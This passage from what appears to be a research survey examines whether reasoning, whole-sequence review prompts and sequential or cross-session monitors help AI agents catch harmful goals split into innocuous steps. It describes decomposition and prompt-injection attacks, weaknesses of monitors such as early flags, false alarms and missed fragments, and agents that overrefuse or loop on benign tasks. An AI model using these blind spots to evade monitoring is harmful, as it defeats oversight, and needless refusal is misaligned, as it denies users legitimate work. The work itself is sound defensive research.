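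Some current results on stated goals come from experiments that changed the agent's reasoning and something else at the same time. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused no harmful tasks in the standard set-up. The researchers then added an explicit safety check to the agent's reasoning and made refusal one of the actions it could choose. Refusals rose above 90%, GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07, and the two models still completed 93% and 99% of the harmless tasks. Because the researchers made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning and how much from giving the agent a clear way to decline.

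Comparisons across models can favor either reasoning or non-reasoning models. *OpenAgentSafety* tested seven models on more than 350 tasks with both benign and malicious users. The reasoning model o3-mini had the worst result, behaving unsafely in 73% of the tasks where unsafe behavior was possible, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the best, at 49%. But o3-mini is a small model from a different company, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Fu and colleagues tested models on harmful goals scattered through long text. At the longest length, Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons before it answers, fulfilled about 85% of the goals, while the older and much smaller GPT-4o-mini fulfilled about 66%. GPT-4o-mini may have fulfilled fewer because it was worse at putting the fragments together.

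*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without explicit reasoning and found that the effect of reasoning depended on the model. Its 750 tasks involve food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. But most of the attacks tamper with the agent's memory, tools or instructions, so an agent could resist them without inferring anything from the order of the steps.

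### Switching reasoning on and off

The clearest comparison comes from *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which nobody intends harm. *SEAM* gave computer-operating agents ordinary office tasks whose danger they could recognize only by combining facts from different screens. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a woman named Mei Lin. The session page lists the hot tub at 40°C, and Mei's client record says she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. No page mentions the conflict. A harmless version of the task is identical except that the water is at 32°C.

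The benchmark has 600 scenarios, each in five versions. The shortest route through a task takes 10 to 12 steps in two applications, and the harm happens when the agent confirms the booking. The booking site's log records which pages the agent opened and what it confirmed, so the outcome doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. The main results cover the 450 scenarios in which the decisive fact is on a page the agent has to visit.

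Zhou and colleagues ran four open-weight or commercially available Chinese models with reasoning off and then with reasoning set to high effort. Without reasoning, the models went ahead with between 71% and 92% of the harmful bookings. Reasoning lowered these rates by 26 to 53 percentage points, while the share of benign twins they completed fell by only 1 to 4 points. If reasoning had just made the models more cautious or less competent, they would have completed far fewer benign twins too, so nearly all of this improvement must come from distinguishing harmful bookings from benign ones.

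The researchers also showed models the pages from each task and asked whether to proceed. Without reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks but also for 38% to 44% of the benign twins. With reasoning, they answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the twins. As evidence that a task was harmful, a "stop" answer had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 without reasoning and at least 6 with it.

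Two other results suggest that reasoning helps models connect facts. When the user's instruction included one sentence stating the danger, the models went ahead in no more than 22% of cases even without reasoning. Without that sentence, they still had the information that hot tubs are risky in pregnancy but did not connect the two pages. Reasoning also helped more with harder connections. It lowered the average rate of harm from 63% to 33% on tasks that only required the agent to look up and match facts, and from 80% to 36% on tasks that involved comparing or adding quantities.

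Reasoning can also lead an agent to more evidence. In some scenarios, the decisive fact was in an email that the task gave no reason to open. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash opened it in 6% of runs with reasoning and in none without. A later build of the same model opened it in 48% of runs with reasoning. That build caused harm in 14% of the runs where it opened the email, compared with 88% of the runs where it didn't.

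Many failures remained with reasoning. Without it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed to mention the decisive fact in 98.8% of its harmful runs. With reasoning, the model wrote down the conflict in at least 63% of its harmful runs but still confirmed the booking.

Adding one sentence to the system prompt, telling the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agent to check the screen for anything unsafe before acting, reduced harm nearly as much as reasoning did. In a repeat of the test, harm fell from 77.6% to 55.5% with the sentence alone, 50.0% with reasoning alone and 28.3% with both. Reasoning may therefore help partly by making the agent more likely to check at all.

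SEAM's main limitation here is that its users are honest. The agent has to recall facts, link them to one person and predict what will happen, but it never has to guess at a hidden goal. In the timetable example, this would be like having a page that states the recipient is dangerous to the woman. Reasoning would probably help less against a harasser who leaves no such page than SEAM's results suggest.

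### The results side by side

None of these benchmarks runs the same agent with reasoning on and off against a malicious user who spreads a harmful goal over several steps of one session. SEAM compares the same agent with reasoning on and off, but it has no malicious user. Fu and colleagues test harmful goals split into fragments, but their models answer a single long prompt and use no tools. STAC and *Unsafer in Many Turns* test agents that use tools against a malicious user, but their reasoning and non-reasoning agents run on different models.

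In the table, harm is the share of harmful tasks that the model carried out. The tests define harmful tasks differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Model | Harm, reasoning off or low | Harm, reasoning on or high | Benign twins completed | Does it isolate reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.0% | 51.9% | 99.1% → 98.0% | Yes |
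| Same | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, later build | 70.9% | 17.5% | 94.4% → 93.0% | Yes |
| Same | Qwen3.8-27B | 75.6% | 40.4% | 93.1% → 91.8% | Yes |
| Same | Qwen3.8-Max | 91.6% | 47.3% | 99.6% → 95.3% | Yes |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 65.5% → 41.8% | Yes, but harm was already near zero |
| Same | GPT-6.1 Sol, low and high effort | 3.6% | 0.2% | 83.6% → 24.2% | Effort only |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-oss-120b, low and high effort, longest text | 88% | 37% | Not comparable | Effort only, and no tools |
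| Li, He and colleagues | Mistral-Small and Magistral-Small | 91.3% | 77.8% | None | No, ability differs |
| Li, Yu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 | 79% | 51% | None | No, developer and safety training differ |

The benign column is needed to interpret the harm rates. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small agent that Zhou and colleagues also tested, caused harm in 45.8% of runs, slightly less than Qwen3.8-Max with reasoning, but it completed only 60.0% of the benign twins. Adjusted for benign completion, the harm rates are 76% for UI-TARS and 50% for Qwen3.8-Max, so UI-TARS was worse at noticing harm.

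### Why single prompts give a different answer

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) is much less favourable to reasoning. The researchers gave four open models 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts, sampled 32 answers to each with reasoning and 32 without, and compared the majority outcomes. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70% to 97% of prompts had the same outcome either way. Where reasoning did change the outcome, no model got better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both types of prompt, while GPT-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both.

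The decision whether to refuse seems to come very early in a model's reasoning. A simple classifier predicted from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token whether the final answer would be a refusal, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. After the first fifth of the reasoning trace, different continuations rarely changed the outcome.

A difference between the tasks could explain why this seems to contradict the SEAM results. A single prompt presents the whole request at once, and the model may have formed a judgement by the time it finishes reading. In SEAM, the model has to connect facts from separate pages before there is anything to judge. If reasoning mainly helps models make connections, it should help a great deal in SEAM and very little with single prompts. Fu and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Both studies include GPT-oss-20b, and more reasoning made it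 much better at refusing harmful goals that it had to piece together.

This explanation is still a guess, because Ri and colleagues used smaller models than most of those in SEAM, and nobody has yet run both kinds of test on the same models. If the explanation is right, reasoning should help most on decomposed tasks.

### Whether more reasoning effort helps

More reasoning effort helps models that often miss the harm, with diminishing returns on easy cases. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-oss-120b the fragments with no other text, it fulfilled 28% of the harmful goals at low effort, 9% at medium and 8% at high. When they scattered the fragments through 64,000 tokens, the figures were 88%, 60% and 37%. Going from medium to high effort therefore lowered the rate by 1 point in the short text and 23 points in the long one. An agent deep into a long session is more like the second case, so a developer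 who sets the effort level by testing short conversations might set it too low.

More reasoning effort did not help the strongest models in SEAM. Claude Opus 5 caused harm in only 0.7% of runs without reasoning, so it had almost no room to improve. At high effort it completed 41.8% of the benign twins, down from 65.5%, mainly because it failed to finish 34.4% of them. GPT-6.1 Sol had a more extreme version of this problem. At high effort it looped until it hit the step limit in 93% of the harmful tasks, so its 0.2% harm rate reflects unfinished tasks and is weak evidence of good judgement. At low effort it had a harm rate of 3.6% and completed 83.6% of the twins, the best combination that Zhou and colleagues found.

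Claude Opus 5 shows that a model can avoid nearly all of these harms without extended reasoning, but it also stopped on many of the benign twins (32.5%). With reasoning, it stopped on 23.8%. Better discrimination may only partly explain this drop, because the agent left many twins unfinished at high effort and might have refused some of them if it had continued.

Reasoning could also make a compliant agent better at causing harm. *TrustMI* reports a small test in which Qwen3.5-9B scored 73.7% on AgentHarm's harmless tasks with reasoning and 68.6% without it. The reasoning version was also allowed to write four times as much, which could explain part of the gain. If reasoning improves performance on harmful tasks by the same proportion, it would have to stop the agent from attempting about 7% of the harmful tasks it would otherwise have tried just to keep the total harm unchanged (68.6 ÷ 73.7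 ≈ 0.93).

The reductions in SEAM are far larger than that, but its users have nothing to hide, whereas a malicious user can design a request so that the model has to reason to comply. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research on chats about several images, in which better reasoning raised attack success because it helped the model decode a concealed request. In a decomposed task, reasoning that connects the search, the timetable and the email might reveal the harasser's purpose, or it might just produce a more accurate timetable.

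## Prompts and monitors that examine the whole sequence

In SEAM, adding a one-sentence instruction to check the screen for anything unsafe reduced harm nearly as much as turning on reasoning. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from getting the model to check for safety problems.

Developers can ask the agent that question by instructing it to review the accumulated steps before it acts, or they can ask a monitor that reads the trajectory as it grows and does not have to complete the task.

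### Instructing the agent to review its steps

A whole-sequence prompt gives the agent a routine to follow before each tool call. The agent lists what the user has requested so far, states what those requests would achieve together, and then decides whether to make the call. In the timetable example, the agent would find nothing wrong in its first review, which would cover a single web search, but its third review would cover all three steps.

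STAC's defence prompt worked like this, but it introduced reasoning and whole-sequence review together, so its results can't separate their effects. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) comes closer to separating them, because even its simplest prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers built 119 scenarios in which several agents each guard one table of innocuous records. One agent might hold customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. Someone who questioned each agent in turn could work out that a named man with no diagnosed heart condition is monitoring himself for one. The researchers paired sensitive inferences like this with benign ones that also require combining several agents' answers.

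The questioner was always Qwen3-32B, and it started with a correct plan. The researchers varied the guarding agents' model and prompt. The last column of the table divides the questioner's failure rate on sensitive inferences by its failure rate on benign ones, so 1.0 means the agents didn't distinguish between the two at all.

| Guarding model | Prompt | Sensitive inferences prevented | Benign inferences completed | Ratio of failure rates |
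|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Reason step by step | 31.1% | 68.9% | 1.0 |
| | Same, with the risky combination and past questions | 29.8% | 64.4% | 0.8 |
| | Infer the questioner's goal | 88.8% | 57.1% | 2.1 |
| | Pool histories and vote | 86.5% | 70.2% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reason step by step | 34.1% | 65.9% | 1.0 |
| | Same, with the risky combination and past questions | 39.1% | 73.9% | 1.5 |
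| | Infer the questioner's goal | 96.6% | 52.9% | 2.1 |
| | Pool histories and vote | 89.9% | 69.7% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | Reason step by step | 70.5% | 63.6% | 1.9 |
| | Same, with the risky combination and past questions | 92.1% | 64.0% | 2.6 |
| | Infer the questioner's goal | 94.2% | 61.6% | 2.5 |
| | Pool histories and vote | 88.0% | 66.3% | 2.6 |

With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not distinguish sensitive inferences from benign ones, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model. The questioner failed to make about a third of each kind, so most of those failures probably had nothing to do with caution. Supplying the past questions and the risky combination helped Gemini a little but did not help Qwen. Prompting the agent to consider the entire sequence of questions and work out what the questioner was after made a much larger difference.

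Besides directing attention to the sequence, that prompt named the risky combination and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on adversarial intent. The history prompt, printed in the paper's appendix, asks only whether the agent can answer the query or should pass it to a colleague, and doesn't mention harm. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from raising the possibility of harm. An agent with the timetable would also have no list of dangerous combinations to check against, so it would probably gain less.

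GPT-5 shows a different pattern. Adding the past questions and the risky combination raised its prevention rate from 70.5% to 92.1%, and telling it to infer the goal added only two more percentage points. A more capable model may infer the purpose of a series of questions without being told to. If so, whole-sequence prompts would matter less as agents improve, but this evidence comes from only one model.

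The voting scheme addresses the problem that each agent sees only a fragment. The agents share the questions they have received and the answers they gave, but not their tables, and then vote on each new question. A single vote is enough to block it. For Qwen and Gemini, this preserved far more benign inferences than the goal prompt did, but let a few more sensitive ones through. Patil and colleagues attribute the result to combining several judgements. Another possible reason is that an agent with the pooled history can see that a questioner has not collected the other dangerous pieces, whereas an agent on its own has to guess.

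### Giving the trajectory to a monitor

A sequential monitor works alongside the agent:

1. After each message or tool call, the software sends the monitor the whole trajectory so far.
2. The monitor writes a short rationale and a suspicion score, for instance from 1 to 10.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the software blocks the next action or refers the case to a person.
4. Otherwise the agent continues, and the monitor repeats the check at the next step.

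This arrangement avoids some of the agent's weaknesses. The monitor gets no credit for sending the email, so it has less reason to focus on the covering note. It can read the original record even after the agent's context holds only a summary. Because the monitor doesn't talk to the user, the user can't read its objections and argue with them, as the attacker in STAC did with the agent's objections.

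Early results were poor. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave 11 models 569 records of agents at work, averaging 2.6 turns, and asked whether each agent had acted safely. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 74%. F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Random guessing would have scored 51%, and most of the models scored lower. GPT-4o caught 85% of the unsafe records but also flagged nearly half of the safe ones.

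Prompting did not reliably help. In *R-Judge*, Yuan and colleagues found that adding a list of risk types to the prompt raised ChatGPT's score from 45% to 71% but lowered the scores of the other three models they tried it on. Training specifically for safety judgements helped more. Llama Guard 2, which was trained this way, scored 72%, compared with 56% for an ordinary chat model built on the same base. These models are now outdated, and *R-Judge* covers risks from accidents or from instructions that outsiders plant in the agent's environment, but not from malicious users.

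*R-Judge* tests whether models can judge records of actions already taken, such as sending an email. In later tests, models judge an action before it is taken. *StepGuard* (2026) evaluates guard models on both *R-Judge* and TS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark in which the model sees the history and a proposed tool call and must judge whether making the call would be unsafe.

The most direct evidence on decomposed tasks comes from Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They started with 582 harmful and 583 benign tasks from DecomposedHarm, an earlier dataset that splits each task into 3 to 13 requests. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's replies and tool calls and simulated the tools' results. The researchers also made a harder version of each harmful conversation by mixing in unrelated harmless requests.

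The researchers then compared monitors that differed in their input and in what they evaluated. In the results below, Gemma is also the monitor, and the researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 10% of benign conversations.

| What the monitor sees | What it judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% |
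| The whole conversation so far | The intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% |
| Relevant quotations that a first model call extracts from the conversation | The quotations | 0.953 | 93.2% |

Seeing the whole conversation cut the share of missed cases from about 22% to between 4% and 7%. The unrelated requests lowered the share flagged by only 1 to 5 percentage points in the harder version.

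But these tasks are easier to detect than the timetable. A monitor given one message at a time still flagged 78% of the harmful conversations, so most of them must have contained a step that looked bad on its own. In one, the agent drafts an email to trick employees into giving up their passwords. The percentages also leave out 105 of the 1,164 harmful conversations, the ones most like the timetable, because the rater found no concretely harmful action in them.

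When used as a monitor, Gemma recognised most of the harmful tasks that it had carried out as an agent. This doesn't show that a model notices more when it doesn't have to do the work. The researchers had prompted Gemma to play the agent to generate test data, so it may have complied despite noticing the harm.

### Seeing more, or reasoning more

Pramod and colleagues' comparison helps to separate the effect of the text a monitor receives from the effect of what it is asked to judge. The monitors in the first and third rows both judge the agent's current action, but the one that also receives what came before flags 16 percentage points more of the harmful conversations. The monitors in the second and third rows receive the same text and judge different things, yet their results differ by only about one point.

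Pramod and colleagues' monitors were all assigned to look for harm, whereas the agents in Patil and colleagues' earlier study were assigned to answer questions. This difference reconciles the result with Patil and colleagues' finding that past questions did little to help two of their three models until the prompt changed. Together, the results suggest that a model needs to see the whole sequence and have some instruction to look for harm, and that the exact wording matters much less for decomposed tasks.

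Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a smaller and less consistent effect than showing the model the whole conversation. Pramod and colleagues tried four prompts from the DecomposedHarm team, each with and without this request. The request raised the AUC for all four prompts on Gemma, by 0.013 to 0.036, but lowered it for all four on Qwen3.6 27B, by 0.004 to 0.024. Showing the whole conversation raised the AUC by about 0.04 to 0.06 on both models.

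This experiment doesn't test reasoning models. Every standard monitor wrote a few sentences before giving its score, so none answered without reasoning, and the Qwen monitors ran with their built-in extended reasoning turned off. When the researchers left it on, the model hit its output limit before giving a score, and its results fell to chance. The limit was too low, so this result doesn't show whether extended reasoning would help a monitor that had enough room to finish its answer.

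The comparison between large and small monitors is more informative. These figures cover the version of the benchmark without the unrelated requests.

| Monitor | Flagged when it sees one message | Flagged when it sees the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 69.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 73.0% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 83.6% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0% | 96.7% |

A model with 4 billion parameters that saw the whole conversation did better than GPT-5.6 Luna when Luna saw one message at a time. For tasks like these, a provider would gain more from a cheap monitor that reads the whole conversation than from an expensive one that sees only a fragment. So many of the benchmark's conversations contain an obvious clue that it is much less certain whether a small model could also weigh three ordinary steps against a plausible story about a father's care.

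### What the monitor reacts to

The choice of what to judge matters more when alarming text doesn't reliably indicate harmful action. Pramod and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an outsider plants a malicious instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. Their harmless examples contained the same planted instruction, but the agent ignored it. The monitor that judged the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, because it reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent followed it. The monitor that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.985.

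In the timetable example, a monitor that judges content might raise an alarm when the search returns a news report about a restraining order, regardless of what the agent does next. The alarm could be a useful warning about the user, but it would be weak evidence of whether the agent was about to cause harm.

The monitors had a similar problem with refusals. The researchers made copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent declined at the first harmful step. With the threshold unchanged, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most models. The whole-conversation monitor gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10 on nearly every model. Those alarms might help a provider looking for malicious users, but not one that wants to interrupt only harmful actions, because the agent had already refused.

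### Timing and cost

A monitor may flag a harmful conversation too early or too late. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if the first flag came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the overall goal. In a 72-message phishing conversation, that window runs from message 25, where the agent commits to sending the deceptive email, to message 68, where it passes on the stolen data.

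By this measure, the whole-conversation monitor's score fell from 95.6% to 16.6%. The monitor that judged actions scored 43.3%, and the one that first extracted quotations scored 49.5%. Nearly all the errors were early flags. Some were only one message early, because the whole-conversation monitor often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it. Others came at preparatory steps, and one of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected came before any harmful content appeared. An early flag prevents more harm than a late one, but a monitor that flags before there is evidence would presumably also flag an honest user who took the same first steps.

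Reading everything also costs more. A simplified version of the researchers' formula for the cost of monitoring one conversation is:

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × samples × tokens written per sample

Suppose a conversation has 70 messages of 200 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads 14,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 70) = 497,000 tokens, about 35 times as many. Doubling the length of the conversation would roughly quadruple the larger total. Checking only the agent's messages lowers the cost, as does using a small model, since prices differ roughly tenfold between model tiers. Step-by-step prompts raise the cost because the monitor writes 10 to 100 times as much text.

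### Harm spread over several sessions

If a user searches on Monday, makes a table on Wednesday and sends it on Friday, each time in a new session, a monitor has to link the three sessions. The full text of every session is usually too long for the monitor to read at once.

Anthropic summarises sessions before judging them. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company monitors Claude when it operates a computer. A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world effects. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and references to typical interactions. Human reviewers check the reports that look serious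 against the original text.

Their example of harm that only appears in aggregate is a click farm. A single request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test, but thousands of them could be used to defraud advertisers. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions didn't specifically mention.

Reviewers judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. These summaries compare well with the ones agents write for themselves, which often drop a user's restrictions. The difference is probably due to the prompt, which calls for intent and consequences. But a reviewer who compares one summary with one interaction can't always tell which details will matter later. If Monday's summary reads "looked up a local resident" and omits her name, nothing connects it to the table on Wednesday.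 Sumers and colleagues say the reports are highly reliable indicators of usage patterns, but they don't publish the share of misuse the system catches.

Brown and colleagues did measure detection, on a benchmark they designed for defences with a memory. To find questions for which an attacker would need a strong model, they kept only those that safety-trained models refused, that strong models without such restrictions gave matching answers to, and that weak models usually got wrong. This left 50 biology questions out of thousands of candidates. The defence has to recognise users who ask harmless-looking fragments of these questions among other queries.

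Their defence uses a classifier to score each prompt on its own, and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's entire history in a buffer. A model then reads each new prompt together with the buffer and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. Adding the buffer raised the AUC of a Llama Guard model trained on similar fragments from 0.76 to 0.79, and that of the larger, general-purpose Llama 3 70B from 0.71 to 0.86. The general-purpose model was worse at judging single prompts but better at connecting them, which again suggests that these are different skills.

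The buffer can miss harmful fragments that look no worse than most of the user's other prompts. A request to turn notes into a table, for example, would probably never enter the buffer, so the model would never examine it alongside the search. The buffer also raised mostly false alarms, with only 13% to 19% of its flags correct when thresholds were set to catch 90% of the misuse.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* extends the idea to harm spread over several accounts. The system scores each request for suspicion, groups it with similar requests from any user, and adds up the scores within each group. If a group's total is high enough, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one operation. About 99% of requests have almost no extra delay because they never reach this last stage.

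In simulated traffic with a hundred benign conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 66% of the attacks while interrupting 1.5% of the benign conversations. A monitor without memory caught 55% at the same rate of interruption. To catch 85%, the system had to interrupt 4.3% of benign conversations, and the monitor without memory 9%. The gain is modest and shrinks as the volume of benign traffic grows. These attacks were all attempts at difficult hacking exercises, which share a technical vocabulary that helps the system group them, while steps such as a name search, a table and an email have much less in common.

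*Magnet* proposes that providers record what a user has gradually become able to do with the system's help, instead of tracking the user's intent. This makes sense when the finished product is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as a working cyberweapon. It would not help with the timetable, because the son and the harasser end up with the same kind of document and differ only in purpose.

### The privacy cost of linking sessions

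Monitoring within one session uses text the provider already processes to produce a reply, but linking sessions creates a new, lasting record of what a person has asked for over weeks or months. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and count interrupting harmless conversations as an ethical drawback.

Patil and colleagues' central finding also applies to the provider's own records. If scattered answers can reveal a man's health worries, so can his scattered questions. A user might ask about a medicine in one session, an employer's sick-pay rules in another and a clinic's opening hours in a third, revealing little in each. A monitor that connects the three to look for misuse could also infer an illness, and so could anyone else with access to its reports. A monitor that recognises hidden purposes more reliably will also uncover more private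 information unrelated to misuse.

One reply is that careful design limits who sees what. Sumers and colleagues say that Anthropic applies the same access rules to summaries as to the original conversations, and that only its safeguards team uses the system. They add that having people read traffic no classifier has flagged would raise its own privacy concerns, and that summaries direct reviewers to a few relevant interactions. This is a good answer to the worry about employees reading private conversations, but a weaker one to the worry about inference, because a summary of someone's habits can reveal more than the conversations behind it, yet the same access rules apply to both.

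Providers could also keep less of each user's history. Brown and colleagues' buffer needs at most 30 prompts per user, and the system that works across accounts sends only its most suspicious groups to a language model. Neither study presents its design as a privacy measure, but both show that linking sessions doesn't require rereading everyone's full history. Discarding prompts weakens detection, however, because the discarded prompts include the ordinary-looking steps that a decomposed task depends on.

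Identity is harder to deal with because a record tied to an account is only as good as the link between the account and a person. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers may want stronger identity or payment checks, and mention banks' know-your-customer rules as a possible model. Such checks would make linked records more useful against misuse, but they would also attach a real name to every honest user's history, including that of a woman asking an agent how to get away from a man like the one in the timetable example. Brown and colleagues leave the design of these checks to others. None of these studies measures how much privacy users lose when their records are linked, so a provider can compare detection rates but can't weigh them against a measured loss of privacy.

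## When suspicion should stop the agent

Agents and monitors usually cannot be certain that a task is harmful, so a developer has to decide how probable harm must be before the work stops. Instead of refusing the whole task, the agent can also ask the user what the work is for, or do most of the work and withhold one step.

### The stopping threshold

Let p be the probability that the task is harmful, B the cost of stopping a benign task and H the cost of completing a harmful one. The expected costs are:

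cost of continuing = p × H

cost of stopping = (1 − p) × B

Stopping is cheaper when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

stop if p > B ÷ (B + H)

With B = 1 and H = 50, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. An agent that stops every task with exactly that probability of being harmful turns away 50 honest users for each harmful one. This is because setting H to 50 makes one completed harmful task as bad as 50 mistaken refusals.

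A 2% threshold is strict. In the timetable example, the probability of harassment was still about 9% even when a remark about arranging care was good evidence of innocence. An agent with a 2% threshold would therefore refuse the son even after he truthfully explained himself. It would help him only if H were below about 10.

H should include only the harm that stopping prevents. When the user asks for the email, he already has the timetable and could send the email himself. If a refusal prevents only a fifth of the harm, H falls from 50 to 10 and the threshold rises to 9%. Withholding one step is a small inconvenience to an honest user, but it protects people only if a malicious user can't easily do that step without the agent.

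### When a question is worth asking

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one and test in between. For an agent, a clarifying question takes the place of the test.

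Suppose that a question costs the user c in time and annoyance, and that a harmful user's answer gives him away with probability d, in which case the agent stops. Suppose also that honest users always answer satisfactorily. Then:

cost of asking = c + p × (1 − d) × H

With B = 1, H = 50, c = 0.05 and d = 0.5, asking is better than continuing once p exceeds 0.2%, and better than stopping until p reaches about 3.7%. A question is therefore worth asking at a tenth of the probability that would justify a refusal if the agent could not ask. Above about 3.7%, even a satisfactory answer would leave the agent too suspicious to continue.

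Lying narrows the range in which asking is the best option, and if only one harasser in twenty gives himself away when asked, asking is never best. "What is this for?" is a weak question because a harasser can claim to be arranging care as easily as the son can. An agent that explains its concern also tells the harasser what he needs to say.

A better question would give a dishonest user something to lose. For example, the agent could offer to copy the email to the person whose week it describes. The son would lose nothing by accepting, because his father has agreed to the arrangement, but a harasser would probably decline or invent an address. If nine in ten harassers failed this check, asking would remain the best option up to about 16%.

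Tests of clarifying questions can fail to account for lying because their simulated users are honest. In one test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user knows exactly what they meant and corrects the agent if it misunderstands. This is a reasonable way to study ambiguity, but it probably overstates how much a question would help against a harasser.

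### Waiting for more evidence

An agent also has to choose when to act on its suspicion. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the standard model of this choice. The observer multiplies the likelihood ratios as observations arrive, and stops when the product reaches an upper or a lower limit. The limits depend on the error rates that the observer will accept:

upper limit ≈ (1 − share of harmful sessions missed) ÷ share of benign sessions stopped

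lower limit ≈ share of harmful sessions missed ÷ (1 − share of benign sessions stopped)

If the observer accepts missing 10% of harmful sessions and stopping 1% of benign ones, the limits are 90 and about 0.1. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

Judged separately, the three steps of the timetable had likelihood ratios of 3, 4 and 5, so the product rises from 3 to 12 to 60. Because it stays below 90, Wald's test would require another observation after the request to send the email. But the agent has nothing more to observe before it sends the file. The recipient's reply might reveal who he is, but it would come afterwards. The agent can't take the email back, so it has to decide before sending it, even if later evidence would be better.

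If the prior odds are 1 to 999 and H is 50 times B, the agent should stop once the product exceeds 999 ÷ 50, or about 20. The product is 3 at the search and 12 at the table, so the agent would do both and then stop at the email.

Earlier in the session, waiting can be the better choice. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models an agent that can keep working or pass the problem up to a helper before a deadline. At each step, the agent compares passing the problem up now with working for one more step and then making the best choice available. More evidence may raise or lower the agent's estimate, and on average leaves it unchanged. Waiting is still valuable because the agent can act on what it learns.

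By the earlier figures, it is worth asking the user a question as early as the first search, when the probability of harassment is 0.3%. But most people who look someone up never go on to email a timetable of that person's week, and the agent can avoid annoying them by waiting until a later step to ask. Waiting works only if the earlier steps do little harm, and a user who reads the search results as they arrive may already have the information he wants.

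Relying only on a final check is also risky. In a further experiment with SEAM, Zhou and colleagues paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the page where its next click would confirm the booking, and asked whether it should go ahead. This lowered the rate of harmful bookings by only 5 percentage points without reasoning and 12 with it. The model answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of the harmful tasks when the decisive fact was on the booking site's own record, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. An agent that waits until the last step to check for harm needs to review the earlier steps explicitly.

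Current agents don't seem to become more careful when an action has lasting effects. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which has a flaw such as a missing detail or contradictory evidence. In their final messages, the agents refused or asked on 63% of the flawed tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 62% of those that only involved reporting information. If the agents had been considering how much harm a mistake could do, the first figure should have been clearly higher.

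Some agents also acted before checking. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight and only then noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 74% of the failures where the flaw emerged during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool result.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1,000 sessions in a million are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones. It raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches for computer break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

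The table applies the same arithmetic to other detectors, assuming every alarm stops a session. The total cost uses B = 1 and H = 50. The last row uses Pramod and colleagues' results for a whole-conversation monitor at their 10% limit on false flags.

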